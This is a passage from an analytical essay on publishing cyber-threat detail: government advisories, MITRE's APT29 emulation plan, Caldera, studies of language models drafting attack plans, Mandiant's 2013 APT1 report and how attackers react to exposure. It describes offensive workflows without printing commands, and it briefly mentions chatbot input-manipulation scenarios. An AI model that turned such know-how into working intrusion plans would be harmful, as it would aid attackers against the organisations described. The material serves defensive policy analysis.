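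AI may make the checklist less useful to such a person. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (1 December 2026) reports numerous US incidents involving software that uses language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA writes that these frameworks make attackers faster and let them reach more targets, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they exploit. An attacker with such software has less need to read an advisory. Defenders can still use the old detection advice, though they will have less time to act on it. CISA does not address where the models learned the techniques, so the alert doesn't show whether removing advisories from training data would have made the frameworks less capable.

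### The judgement behind publication

The Australian Signals Directorate (2023) explained that the Volt Typhoon advisory gives examples of commands and detection signatures to help defenders hunt for the activity. In the telecom case, the NSA and its partners also ask victims to share what they know, calling the way the intruders first got in "a critical information gap."

The agencies also labeled both the telecom and QTFY advisories TLP:CLEAR, the most open marking in the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far recipients may pass information on. FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), published in October with ten signatories, states that authors may use this marking for information with "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse". The phrase is standard wording, so it does not prove that anyone weighed each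 command separately. But the agencies could have used narrower markings for anything they wanted to restrict, and in the Volt Typhoon advisory they blanked out passwords, user names and other details while leaving the commands readable.

The signatories' judgement deserves weight because they investigate intrusions, and some of them, including the NSA, also conduct intelligence operations and know what an intruder finds useful. They printed attackers' commands in 2023 and again in 2025, when many more governments signed. But they are judging a practice that is part of their job, and they are more likely to hear from an organisation that found an intruder than from a criminal who copied a command. None of these advisories reports how many organisations found Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon by following its instructions, or how many other attackers copied what it printed.

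## Published plans for imitating real attackers

Defenders can search old logs for the commands in an advisory, but they need a test to find out whether they would notice the next intrusion. CISA (2023) described an assessment in which a red team attacked an organisation with a mature security programme. Requests for a second login factor kept the team out of one sensitive system, but the defenders never detected the team's activity, even when it tried to provoke a response.

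Adversary emulation is a test of this kind that imitates one known attacker. The testers reproduce a group's recorded behaviour on a network they have permission to attack, and see what the defenders notice. Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025), in *Bounty Hunter*, contrast this with penetration tests, which usually have a narrow scope and focus on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A penetration tester can use any method that works, but someone emulating the invented group from the PDF break-in would keep to that group's methods, including the large transfer to an unusual port at the end. The company might then learn that it had no sensor that could detect the theft, a gap that a penetration test would have missed if it stopped at the unpatched database.

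### The plan for APT29

Strom and colleagues name adversary emulation as one of the uses that drove ATT&CK's design. MITRE released its first emulation plan, for a group called APT3, in 2017. By 2020 several plans existed in different formats, and Baker and Carver's *Introducing the all-new Adversary Emulation Plan Library* (2020) announced a shared library and a common structure for them. The library opened that September with a plan for FIN6, a criminal group that had stolen an estimated $400 million through payment card data, according to MITRE's *Center for Threat-Informed Defense Releases FIN6 Adversary Emulation Plan*. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) now has 11 full plans, each for a named group, and 12 "micro" plans for behaviours that many groups share, such as clearing logs.

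Baker and Carver used the plan for APT29, an espionage group whose targets appear to match Russian interests, as their template. MITRE first wrote the plan for a 2019 evaluation of security products. The plan begins like a threat intelligence report, with an *APT29 Intelligence Summary* that condenses 16 public sources, plus contributions from Kaspersky, Microsoft and SentinelOne, into an account of the group's targets, methods and software.

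The next part, MITRE's *APT29 Operations Flow*, puts the methods in order. It has two scenarios because the group has worked at two speeds. In the first, the attackers send phishing emails widely, grab what they can from whoever opens one, and switch to stealthier tools once they realise the victim is valuable. In the second, they pick the target in advance and work slowly until they control the whole Windows network. The first scenario combines behaviour from five families of malware, so it is a plausible APT29 intrusion assembled from several reports rather than a re-enactment of a particular intrusion.

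MITRE's *Scenario 1* then breaks the first scenario into ten steps:

1. A user opens a program disguised as a Word document.
2. The attacker collects documents and sends them out.
3. The attacker installs a stealthier tool and gains higher privileges.
4. The attacker removes the first tool and surveys the machine.
5. The attacker sets up two ways to get back in after a restart.
6. The attacker steals passwords and keys.
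7. The attacker records the screen, clipboard and keystrokes, and sends out more files.
8. The attacker moves to a second machine with stolen credentials.
9. The attacker collects files there and deletes the traces.
10. The testers restart the first machine and check that both ways back in work.

Each step lists the commands to type, followed by the intelligence that justifies the step. The deletions in steps 4 and 9 imitate APT29's known habit of covering its tracks and don't restore the defender's machines. Both ways back in are still active when the scenario ends, so the organisation needs to do its own clean-up.

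The testers also need software to stand in for APT29's malware. MITRE's *Scenario 1 Infrastructure* describes and supplies four ready-to-run programs that model it, all adapted from two public red-team tools. MITRE stores the plan's program files in password-protected archives and prints the password beside them. This may prevent someone from running one by accident, but it doesn't prevent misuse. The plan's front page, MITRE's *APT29*, has only one other barrier, a notice that users must have explicit prior authorisation.

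### From a sentence to something that runs

The plan cites its sources under each step, so a reader can compare what the reports recorded with what MITRE added:

| Purpose | What the cited reports recorded | What the plan adds |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting files | CosmicDuke stole files whose extensions matched a fixed list | A list of file types and a command that finds and packs them |
| Bringing in a second tool | MiniDuke received further malware inside image files | Commands to upload an image with a hidden script and run it |
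| Surviving a restart | CosmicDuke installed a Windows service | A script that creates such a service |

A defender who reads only the middle column knows what to look for but can't easily check whether the detection works. With the right-hand column, the same defender can carry out the step and see whether an alert appears. That column also helps a novice intruder. Someone who reads that a group "installed a Windows service" still has to find out how to do it, how to get the details right and what to do next, and the plan explains all three. This makes the plan much more actionable than the reports it cites, although it adds no new behaviour.

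The plan still leaves out parts of a real attack. Scenario 1 starts after the phishing email has arrived, and a tester plays the user by double-clicking the file, so the plan doesn't help anyone get past a mail filter or persuade a stranger to open the file. The testers also prepare the network and know an administrator's password beforehand. Baker and Carver write that the plans don't copy an attacker exactly but reproduce enough to generate realistic traces for defenders. An intruder would want the same result with as few traces as possible.

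The plan's layout is awkward for a developer filtering training data. A filter could drop the script files and keep the intelligence summary, which contains no commands. But the page for Scenario 1 alternates blocks of commands with blocks of cited intelligence. Removing that page would also remove the explanation of why each step is included, which a defensive model would need to judge whether a test resembles the real group.

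### Atomic Red Team and Caldera

Running a full plan takes skilled people, and many organisations have no red team. Atomic Red Team, an open library started by the security company Red Canary, offers single tests instead. Each test performs one ATT&CK technique, so a defender who has written a detection rule can trigger the behaviour once and see whether the rule works. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues report that the tests cover 14 of ATT&CK's 15 tactics. Compared with a report, a test adds a working command but leaves out who used the technique, what came before it and what the attacker wanted. This makes it a poor guide to an intrusion and a poor way to check any defence that works by connecting several events.

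Caldera, MITRE's free emulation platform, links individual attack actions together. A small program on each test machine receives instructions from a central server, carries them out and sends back the results. The operator can give Caldera a fixed sequence, or assign values to goals such as stealing sensitive files and let the software choose actions that lead to them. According to Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues, Caldera has more than 1,700 actions, nearly all for use after the initial break-in. MITRE also publishes the APT29 plan in a machine-readable format, which its *Machine-Readable APT29 Emulation Plans* presents as a starting point for tools like Caldera. Once someone has adapted the plan, the operator no longer needs to understand each command, which helps small security teams and would also help unskilled intruders.

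It is less certain how closely the software resembles a human attacker. *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* (2026) found that the emulators it tested produced similar intrusion alerts, except that Caldera triggered significantly more when it started with elevated privileges. Caldera may therefore be easier to detect than the attackers a team is worried about.

### MITRE's product evaluations

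Security software vendors also submit their products to MITRE for testing against these plans. MITRE writes a plan from public intelligence about one or more groups, carries it out against every participating product and publishes what each one detected. Using the same attack lets buyers compare the results, which would be hard if each vendor chose its own. MITRE's *ATT&CK Evaluations Library Overview* describes the plans collected from past rounds, which others can run from start to finish or one test at a time. Anyone who doubts a result can repeat the attack if they can build a similar network.

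The scenarios have changed since APT29. Trend Micro, which took part in a more recent round, describes one in which the attacker phishes an employee's credentials and login tokens, explores the company's internal network, and then crosses into its Amazon cloud account to create a new administrator. An organisation that tested only its office computers would miss the cloud part of this attack.

A published plan becomes a weaker test as defenders learn it. Vendors can tune a product to recognise the plan's exact programs and commands, and the product may then miss the same technique carried out with another tool. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues therefore want emulators that can vary the attack path between runs and also repeat a path exactly for comparison, as their own software does.

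### Plans drafted by language models

Writing a plan is slow. Baker and Carver list the steps as researching the group, mapping its behavior to ATT&CK, building custom tools, setting up a test network, writing the plan, running trials and doing a final review. A language model that could turn a report directly into a working plan would save most of this work. Its success rate would also give some idea of how close a report already is to an attack.

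ATT&CK's own data lacks much of what an attack plan needs. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (Ferraz, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) examined whether software could turn the machine-readable version of the catalogue into multi-stage attacks. The data lists techniques but not their order, the conditions each step depends on or the kind of system it needs. Only 35.6 per cent of techniques appeared in any recorded campaign. The researchers ran two campaigns in Caldera, but only after analysts had supplied the missing settings and assumptions. An attacker working from ATT&CK alone would have to fill the same gaps.

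In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency, each about 40 pages long and rich in operational detail. The models extracted the attacker's goals, turned them into steps for a particular test network and passed the steps to Caldera. When a step failed, the models received the error message and tried to repair the step up to three times.

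Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had the best overall results. Its plans averaged 27 steps, of which 69.6 per cent ran the first time and 84.2 per cent ran after repairs. Drafting and repairing a plan took a little over three minutes and cost about 35 cents. But the plans reproduced only 52 per cent of the techniques in the reports, and about a quarter of the techniques they included were not in the reports. A defender who relied on such a plan would leave much of the group's reported behaviour untested.

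No human corrected the commands, but the researchers had already built the network, installed the services each attack needed, switched off the antivirus software and written a description of the network for the model. In the example that Choi and colleagues print, this description includes a valid login, and the attack server already holds a program for gaining higher privileges. The instructions also allowed the model to insert a harmless placeholder where a real command was impossible, and Choi and colleagues do not report how many of the successful steps were placeholders. The 84 per cent therefore measures whether the model can write commands that run on a prepared and undefended network, and is weak evidence of whether it could break into a company.

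Choi and colleagues also ran their software on ten reports from the collection used by an earlier system, AURORA, which included US government advisories. Only 32.9 per cent of steps worked at first, and 65.2 per cent after repairs. They attribute the drop to the reports in that collection, which are much shorter and give the model less detail to work from. The test network was also different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail, but it suggests that operational detail in a report helps the model produce working commands. AURORA reached 60.7 per cent without repairs by choosing from a library of 5,555 commands already known to work, and it left some steps for a person to complete. Models have improved quickly since these experiments, and newer ones probably need less detail.

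### Should anyone be able to download them?

The main argument for releasing plans openly is that few organisations can afford to research and build one for APT29, and if each did so privately, nobody could compare results or correct mistakes. Richard Struse, who directed the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, said the library makes it "much easier for defenders around the world" to test themselves against specific attackers. The Center made the micro plans for teams without a red team, which could least afford to write their own. It is also extending the approach to attacks on AI systems. In May 2026 it described a first set of scenarios in which attackers manipulate an organisation's chatbot through its input. It plans to release the code publicly. Neither the Center nor MITRE has shown how many organisations improved their detection by running a plan.

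Critics of public offensive tools object that intruders get the same free software, already tested and documented. A licence that lets anyone copy and adapt a plan can't restrict it to authorised testers. Imitation may also make it harder to identify the real attackers. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a paper on AI agents that emulate particular groups, is subtitled "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution". The worry is reasonable, because if software can behave like APT29, such behaviour is weaker evidence that APT29 was there.

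Attackers do use public tools. MITRE's summary lists 17 pieces of software linked to APT29. Eleven are malware families associated with the group, one is a commercial product for simulating attacks, and five are openly available. Of those five, only Mimikatz, which extracts Windows passwords, is mainly an attack tool. The others are for remote administration, secure deletion and anonymous browsing. Even a well-resourced espionage group uses free software when convenient, but a group that writes its own malware could presumably have managed without it. Less capable criminals would gain more, though one group's list is not enough to tell how much. The list also covers only tools, and there is no comparable record of intruders following an emulation plan.

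Attack plans can also be published in part. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues released the software that plans an attack but withheld the most sensitive actions it can perform. Defenders can still use it with Caldera's existing actions, but intruders have to find the withheld ones elsewhere. Language models weaken this compromise because they can write some of the missing commands from a detailed report. They also weaken the case for withholding plans while leaving the reports public, although a tested plan is still more reliable than a model's draft in which one step in six fails. A red team that wants a model to help draft plans may need one of the less restricted access tiers that developers reserve for vetted customers.

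## The 2013 APT1 report and what followed its publication

Organisations that publish attack detail rarely report what happened next. Mandiant's APT1 report is an exception because the company kept watching the group afterwards, and rival firms, reporters and a commission that advises the US Congress also looked at whether exposure had changed anything.

### What Mandiant published

Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins for clients, published *APT1* on 18 February 2013. The report attributed seven years of espionage against 141 organisations to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. The unit is a signals intelligence bureau with a twelve-storey building in the Pudong district of Shanghai. The intruders stayed in victims' networks for an average of 356 days in the cases where Mandiant could determine the length of stay. They took 6.5 terabytes from one victim in ten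 months.

The case against the unit rests on many pieces of circumstantial evidence. APT1 reached its victims through other people's compromised computers, and Mandiant recorded 1,905 logins to these machines over two years. The intruder's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese in 97 per cent of the logins. Of the 832 IP addresses the logins came from, 817 were in China, mostly in four Shanghai networks, two of which serve Pudong. Mandiant also described three operators. One, UglyGorilla, had registered an attack domain in 2004 with the email address he used on a Chinese military forum. The only other explanation Mandiant conceded, and thought unlikely, was that a second secret organisation was doing the same work right outside the unit's gates.

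A separate chapter describes the group's methods from the first phishing email to the theft. In one case a recipient replied that he wasn't sure an attachment was genuine, and within 20 minutes someone from APT1 wrote back "It's legit." The attachments installed backdoors, programs that let an intruder control a machine remotely. The group's best-known backdoor fetched a web page and read instructions hidden in its code, often in the comments, which is why other companies called the group Comment Crew. Mandiant found little that was unusual in the later stages. The intruders stole passwords with public tools, explored the network with commands built into Windows and packed files into password-protected archives. The main exception was two programs for stealing email.

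The contents help detection, attribution and imitation to very different degrees:

| Content | Detection | Attribution | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,046 domain names | Searching logs for contact with the group's servers | Some registrations list Shanghai | Practically none |
| 1,007 file hashes | Exact matches for known malware | Little | None |
| 13 encryption certificates | Recognising the group's encrypted traffic | Little | Little, since these are public certificates |
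| Descriptions of over 40 malware families | Recognising a tool after its file has changed | Dates and errors in English that hint at the programmers | Ideas for features, but no finished tool |
| The attack lifecycle | Behaviour to look for at each stage | Little | Two short scripts, a list of public tools and the order of the steps |
| Videos of intruders at work | Some | Some | Some |
| Operators, Shanghai networks and army documents | Little | Most of the case | None |

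The domain names and hashes alone account for the "over 3,000 indicators" that Mandiant advertised. By count, most of the release therefore falls in the lower half of the Pyramid of Pain and would be almost useless to an imitator.

The lifecycle chapter, by contrast, contains details a beginner could have used. It includes two scripts, one that gathers information about a network and one that packs up stolen files, and it names eight tools for extracting password hashes, most with a web address. But the tools were already public, and the first script runs a series of ordinary Windows commands. Rich Mogull (2013), in *Mandiant Verifies, but Don't Expect the Floodgates to Open*, observed that most of the report is about tracking the group, and that earlier reports had already covered much of its material on attack steps.

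### Why Mandiant gave up its advantage

Mandiant published the 2013 APT1 report despite its policy of not disclosing such material, and its paying customers already had the indicators. The company said it did so mainly to establish attribution, because without a solid link to China, observers could go on dismissing the intrusions as uncoordinated crime. It also wanted to equip defenders who were not its clients.

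Mandiant wrote that many of the techniques in the report work much better when attackers don't know about them, and that publishing some kinds of indicator "dramatically shortens their lifespan". It was evidently referring to its own ways of tracking the group. McWhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, wrote more bluntly that the company risked losing much of its ability to collect intelligence on APT1. Mandiant judged that the benefits outweighed this risk, though it hoped only to raise the unit's costs temporarily. It also expected reprisals from China and a good deal of criticism.

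In its explanation, Mandiant did not list copying by other attackers among the downsides of publishing. It did edit the material to prevent another kind of harm. Of the 2,551 domain names it knew of, it left out those that identified victims by name. Either Mandiant thought the report would give other attackers negligible help or it did not consider the question, and the explanation does not show which.

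### Defenders and attackers react within days

On 19 February an engineer at Sourcefire, the company behind the intrusion detection system Snort, announced that new detection rules would go out that day. Granger (2013) pointed out in the same email exchange, *Mandiant APT1 Report*, that Sourcefire had issued nearly 800 rules for many of the same domains the previous May. Defenders therefore already had some of what Mandiant revealed, which reduces both the benefit and the harm of publishing it.

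Symantec (2013), which had tracked the group for six years, released hundreds of further indicators within a week of the report. *Mandiant APT1 Report*, a TaoSecurity blog post by Mandiant's chief security officer, Richard Bejtlich, lists 25 of the best responses from the first 12 days, including a script for watching network traffic, rules for recognising the malware and Bianco's post on the Pyramid of Pain.

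The indicators were harder to use than to download. Shadowserver's *Comment Group Cyber Espionage* warned that a substantial number of the listed domains had expired or passed to new owners. A computer that contacted one of these might still be infected, but the server it reached probably no longer belonged to the group. Rick Holland, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in *After lull, PLA 'Comment Crew' hasn't changed cyber-espionage tactics* (2013) that many companies he spoke to lacked the skills, equipment or old logs to look for APT1. The speed of the response therefore shows that specialists wanted the data, but not how many organisations found an intruder with it, a number nobody published.

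APT1 reacted just as quickly. Essner's Mandiant slides, *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (2014), describe business as usual on the Monday of publication. On Tuesday, the group parked its domains, changed their registration records, deleted backdoors and working files from victims' machines, and planted new backdoors. The New York Times' *Chinese Hackers Resume Attacks on U.S. Targets* (2013) reports Mandiant's finding that only "a sliver" of the 3,000 indicators stayed in operation. Bejtlich told US senators that the group "went bye-bye for now", according to Softpedia's *Chinese Hackers Start Cleaning Their Tracks After Mandiant Report*.

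Jaime Blasco, who had tracked the same group at the security company AlienVault, saw much less of this, saying in *Unmasked, But Unfazed* (2013) that the attackers had shut down some of their infrastructure, "but not much". The group may not have finished by then, roughly a week after the report was published, or the two companies may have been watching different servers. By late May, according to CRN's *Mandiant*, McWhorter wrote that APT1 had stopped using the vast majority of the infrastructure that the indicators exposed.

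### Five months to recover

Estimates of how long the disruption lasted range from one month to five. According to a draft report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, described in Washington Free Beacon's *China Cyber Espionage Grows*, attacks were down for a month. In mid-May, The New York Times reported that the group was operating at 60 to 70 per cent of its earlier level, based on a study Mandiant did at the newspaper's request. APT1 was back to normal within 160 days, according to Mandiant's annual report for 2014, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014).

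These figures are compatible if the month refers to the quietest period and the 160 days to a full recovery. The newspaper reported that the attacks gradually resumed over the two months before mid-May, which supports that reading. The 160-day figure is the best founded, because Mandiant counted sessions between the group's servers and infected machines and compared 2013 with the three previous years. That comparison matters because the report came out just after the Chinese New Year holidays, when a lull was normal.

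The group's changes are more informative than the length of its pause. According to The New York Times, it attacked many of the same victims from new servers, using the same malware with minor modifications. McWhorter wrote in May that the group was shifting towards new tools as well as new infrastructure, but the rival company CrowdStrike told the newspaper that it was "business as usual" apart from a few minor changes in tactics. Another company, Cyber Squared, also found little change in late April, based on a single malicious file. Bejtlich called that research "a little thin" in *After lull, PLA 'Comment Crew' hasn't changed cyber-espionage tactics*.

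Essner adds that the attackers changed only the indicators Mandiant had disclosed, not those it had withheld, and that a year later their targets and TTPs were the same as before. The slides include no counts, but the pattern fits Bianco's pyramid. Most of the published domain names stopped being useful for spotting new attacks within days or weeks, while the descriptions of behaviour were still accurate a year later. A training-data filter that kept the indicators and dropped the attack lifecycle would have kept mostly outdated information and removed the descriptions that were still accurate.

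### Did other Chinese groups notice?

Mandiant's statements about how other Chinese groups reacted to the report contradict each other. In May 2013, the company wrote in a follow-up, quoted in SecurityWeek's *China’s APT1 Changing Tactics, Rebuilding*, that it had seen "no significant changes" in the operations of the more than 20 other Chinese groups it tracked. Kevin Mandia, the chief executive, told The New York Times that other groups "that also wear uniforms" hadn't even bothered to slow down. Yet according to Essner, every suspected Chinese group acted in coordination after the report, and the slides present this as confirmation of central control.

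The earlier account deserves more weight because Mandiant gave it closer to the events and the slides contain no measurements to support the claim. There was at least one exception. APT12, which was linked to a break-in at the New York Times, took up to 150 days to return to normal, according to SiliconANGLE. The newspaper had disclosed the break-in in January, so APT12 may have been reacting to its own exposure.

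The disagreement affects how much of APT1's pause one can attribute to the report. If the other groups carried on as usual, they serve as a rough comparison, and a general slowdown in Chinese espionage can't explain APT1's pause. If they all paused, there is no such comparison.

The US government also released technical indicators that week, in a bulletin that officials had sent out through secure channels and that US-CERT (2013) announced on 22 February. The commission's draft noted that the dip in attacks coincided with a government list of IP addresses used by the Chinese hackers. The clean-up on 19 February came before the bulletin, so Mandiant's report very probably prompted it. The length of the pause is harder to attribute to either release.

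### Diplomacy and indictments

The political events after the report don't clearly show that it succeeded. The White House issued a strategy against the theft of trade secrets on 20 February, two days after the report appeared. EBSCO's *China's Cyber Invasion* credits the report with setting the stage for the strategy, but officials must have been working on it already. In April, China agreed to a joint working group on cyber issues. Then Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed the scale of American spying. The commission thought his disclosures had undermined the effort to shame China.

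In 2014 US prosecutors indicted five officers of Unit 61398, including Wang Dong, whom Mandiant had identified as UglyGorilla. The prosecutors may not have relied on Mandiant, because the government could draw on its own evidence and evidence from the victims. American intelligence agencies had long known about the unit, according to The New York Times.

ThreatDown's *The Advanced Persistent Threat Files* dates the decline of APT1's kind of indiscriminate collection from 2015, when the Chinese and American presidents discussed cyber espionage. That was more than two years after the report, and the indictments had come in between. Earlier assessments were negative. Larry Wortzel, a member of the commission, testified in *China's Military Modernization and Cyber Activities* (2014) that exposure "merely" led the unit to change its tools and infrastructure so that future intrusions would be harder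 to detect and attribute. The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014) reports that Mandiant itself concluded that year that the revelations had not yet produced a diplomatic solution.

### The objections

Some researchers doubted that Mandiant had found the right culprit. Thinkst (2013), a security firm, called the data interesting but thought it left too many open questions to point conclusively to the unit. Jeffrey Carr (2013), in *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report*, objected that Mandiant relied on the attackers' proximity to the unit and made geographical mistakes. He gave Mandiant some credit for considering other explanations but thought such a serious conclusion needed a more rigorous method.

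The day after publication, Rich Mogull wrote that he found the attribution persuasive because Mandiant drew on several sources and the alternatives seemed far less likely. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had also read classified reports, called Mandiant's report "essentially correct" (quoted in Essner). The attribution was probably right, though Feinstein's endorsement rests on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. It matters little for detection, because a domain name that controls malware is worth blocking whoever owns it.

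Other critics said that Mandiant had shown no regard for researchers who were still investigating Chinese groups. An attacker who learns of an investigation can change servers and leave the investigator with nothing. Nick Selby, a security practitioner who defended the report in the magazine *CSO*, replied that the community already knew most of the information at a high level, so publishing it did little harm to active cases. He also thought that his profession kept too much secret. He estimated that investigators were covering only 5 to 10 per cent of known incidents and established who was responsible in about 5 per cent of those.

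Selby's argument about secrecy is reasonable, but he gives no evidence on how many investigations suffered. APT1's clean-up on the first day, 19 February, shows that the critics were right about how publication can harm investigations, because the files and backdoors the group deleted were no longer there for anyone else to study.

Critics also called the report marketing. Mandiant released it shortly before the RSA Conference, the industry's largest gathering, and Selby agreed that it was self-serving. He thought that didn't matter if it helped defenders, and said he now spent less time persuading clients that such attacks were real. Mandiant's commercial motive doesn't make the hashes it published less accurate, but it does make the report's effects harder to judge, because so much of the evidence for them comes from Mandiant.

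### What one case can show

Mandiant measured the drop in APT1's activity, its recovery and the behaviour of the other groups. Much of the press coverage repeats those measurements, so agreement among the articles adds little independent evidence. Mandiant had reason to exaggerate the report's impact, but it also had reason to stress that the threat persisted, because it sold protection against it. Its finding that APT1 recovered completely is fairly credible, because the result is awkward for Mandiant and because CrowdStrike and the commission also described the group as active again. The finding that the report hindered the group for five months has less outside support.

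There is also no equivalent group that Mandiant investigated but left unexposed to compare with APT1. Comparisons with APT1's earlier years, the unreleased indicators and perhaps the other Chinese groups partly make up for this. They are strong evidence that publication caused the sudden change of servers, but they can't establish whether fewer companies lost data over the following year or whether another group would react in the same way. Answering those questions requires measurements across many reports and indicators.

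Mandiant's May follow-up, its 2014 slides and the New York Times article don't describe any other group copying APT1's methods from the report. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because all three were about whether APT1 had stopped. Two items on the list in TaoSecurity concern criminals who exploited the report's fame by sending phishing emails with a supposed Mandiant report as bait, but they needed only the company's name and none of the attack detail.

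An intruder who learned phishing, public password tools and built-in Windows commands from Mandiant's report would be hard to recognise, because all three were common before February 2013. The reconnaissance script would be a better clue. If investigators had found exact copies of it in unrelated break-ins only after publication, the report would be a plausible source.

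## What attackers do with reports about them

APT1 started abandoning its servers the day after a Mandiant report exposed it, so someone in the group had read the report or at least heard about it. Attackers can use such reports to find out which of their own servers, tools and habits defenders know about, to learn methods that other groups have used, or to build malware similar to what a report describes.

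Researchers have repeatedly caught attackers checking whether they had been exposed, but there is much less evidence that attackers learn methods from reports about other groups. Security researchers have rebuilt malware from a write-up as a test, but documented cases of criminals doing this are harder to find.

### What happens to an indicator after publication

US officials have defended exposing intrusions as a way to "impose costs" on attackers, who must spend time and money replacing whatever defenders can now recognise. In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (2025), Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues tested whether attackers abandon an indicator once it is released. They had hoped to study indicators released by governments, but there were too few, so they used the feeds of two leading commercial vendors, which listed about 236 million indicators in just under a year.

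A partner organisation had kept a year of metadata from several government networks, showing, for example, which outside addresses the computers had exchanged traffic with. The researchers never saw the content. The partner searched the records for the vendors' indicators and found 1.04 billion matches, or "sightings". Because the records began well before most indicators came out, the researchers could see when each one had been active. They counted sightings up to 50 days before and after an indicator first appeared in a feed, and other windows gave similar results.

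Of the indicators that appeared in the traffic, 81 per cent were last seen before publication. Half had disappeared at least 27 days earlier. Only 1.2 per cent were published before any of their activity. A customer who used the feeds only to block live traffic would have missed most of this activity, although a search of old logs could still have revealed it.

Nearly all the sighted indicators came from one vendor, and activity on them peaked about 30 days before the vendor listed them. In the vendor's data, indicators that appeared on free public blocklists reached the paid feed after a similar delay. Some attackers may therefore have dropped an address after seeing it on a free list, weeks before the date that Bouwman and colleagues treat as publication.

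The researchers then estimated how much sightings changed at publication. For each indicator and each day, they recorded a one if it appeared in the traffic and a zero if not, which gave about 25 million entries. The chance of a sighting was about 21 per cent on a day before publication and 5 per cent on a day after. But this simple comparison doesn't account for some indicators being easier to spot than others, or for some weeks being busier for all of them. A fixed-effects regression does, because it compares each indicator only with itself and removes any rise or fall shared by all indicators on the same calendar day.

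That left a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the daily chance of a sighting. An indicator that would otherwise have appeared on 20 days out of 100 would appear on about 17. The model explained 8.1 per cent of the variation over time within the same indicator, which Bouwman and colleagues call small but meaningful. Whether an indicator appears on a given day therefore depends mostly on things the model doesn't include.

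Even the 3.2-point drop may not be a reaction to publication, because sightings were already falling beforehand and may have just kept falling. An indicator also gets into a feed because somebody has seen it in use, so activity would tend to peak before publication even if no attacker read the feed. The researchers could not check which matches were real attacks, but they argue that false alarms would be unrelated to the publication date and so would only add noise. To establish cause, a vendor would have to withhold some indicators at random, which would leave customers exposed to attacks it knew about.

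The study is also a poor guide to how attackers react to a public report. The feeds went to paying customers, and an attacker without access would not have known that an address was on the list. Bouwman and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might respond differently to a public release. They also measured indicators, about 99 per cent of them IP addresses, which are near the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain. An intruder who only moved to a new address would look the same in these data as one who had changed every technique.

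By contrast, half of the 92 newly registered domain names in the study were still turning up at least 28 days after publication. The sample is small, but these were among the indicators most likely to be malicious, and their owners evidently either did not know about the listing or did not care.

Attackers may also abandon addresses quickly because they expect someone to find them. Bouwman and colleagues cite earlier research on spammers, who used 66 per cent of their abusive addresses for only a day because email providers kept blocking them. If espionage groups do the same, threat intelligence does hinder them, even though no single publication has a visible effect. This explanation is plausible, but the data would look the same if the attackers had finished what they were doing.

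### Attackers look themselves up

In September 2025, MITRE added technique T1681 to ATT&CK to describe attackers who read threat intelligence. MITRE ATT&CK's *Search Threat Vendor Data* (2025) covers attackers who look for information about their own campaigns or those of other groups with similar targets or aims. But both of its procedure examples, one about a Chinese group and one about a North Korean group, describe attackers looking for information about themselves.

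The Chinese group is UNC3886, which spies on defence, technology and telecom organisations by breaking into systems that ordinary monitoring software doesn't cover. *VMware ESXi Zero-Day Used by Chinese Espionage Actor* (Marvi, Slaybaugh and colleagues, 2023) says that Mandiant had seen the group replace published file names and hashes in less than a week. The report therefore focuses on the group's methods, so that defenders could recognise the attack whatever malware or commands the group used.

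If a group discards published hashes within days, the most useful thing left to publish is how the group operates. Attackers who read reports closely therefore give publishers a reason to include more of the detail that AI developers worry about and that a hazard classifier is more likely to flag.

Researchers could watch the North Korean group read reports about itself. *Contagious Interview*, by Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion, describes operators who invite job seekers, mostly in cryptocurrency, to fake interviews and trick them into running malware. On 11 March 2025 Validin, a company whose website lets users look up what is known about a domain or address, published a blog post about North Korean infrastructure. About a day later, the operators opened a batch of free accounts there within roughly 15 minutes. Milenkoski's team at SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company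 SentinelOne, recognised several of the email addresses from the group's servers. Validin blocked the accounts but later left one open to see what its owner would do.

The operators did not search for any of the indicators in the blog post, which had apparently only drawn their attention to the site. They mostly searched for items that had recently appeared in a free public list of North Korean indicators, sometimes less than an hour before. In one case, five accounts looked up the same domain within about 90 seconds. After the first search, the chat service Slack fetched the page, as it does to preview a link, so one operator had probably posted the link for the others.

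The operators also used Validin to check domain names before buying them, presumably to avoid any that defenders had already flagged. They searched for one name about eight minutes before registering it, then kept checking it for weeks. This benefit to attackers comes from indicators that a filter would classify as harmless, not from details of attack methods.

Yet the operators changed very little. When they found that a title shared by several of their websites could expose them, they changed it on one site and left it on others. When providers shut down their servers, they mostly set up new ones. This was evidently enough, since logs from only a few servers recorded more than 230 people who responded to the fake job offers between mid-January and the end of March. Milenkoski and colleagues suggest that North Korea's revenue quotas may also make operators compete to protect their own servers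 instead of fixing a weakness they all share.

The researchers published the group's indicators and methods anyway. They expected the operators to adapt, but thought it better to help potential victims than to withhold the information indefinitely. They also had other, undisclosed ways of tracking the group.

Some attackers want to see reports before publication. IT Brew's *North Korean hackers may be plotting to steal threat intel* (2024) describes unfinished malware from ScarCruft, a North Korean group, that used a genuine research document about another group as bait. Milenkoski thought ScarCruft might be trying to steal unpublished information from security researchers. A group that knew what researchers were about to publish could replace its servers before any defender had a list of the old ones.

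### How groups change after exposure

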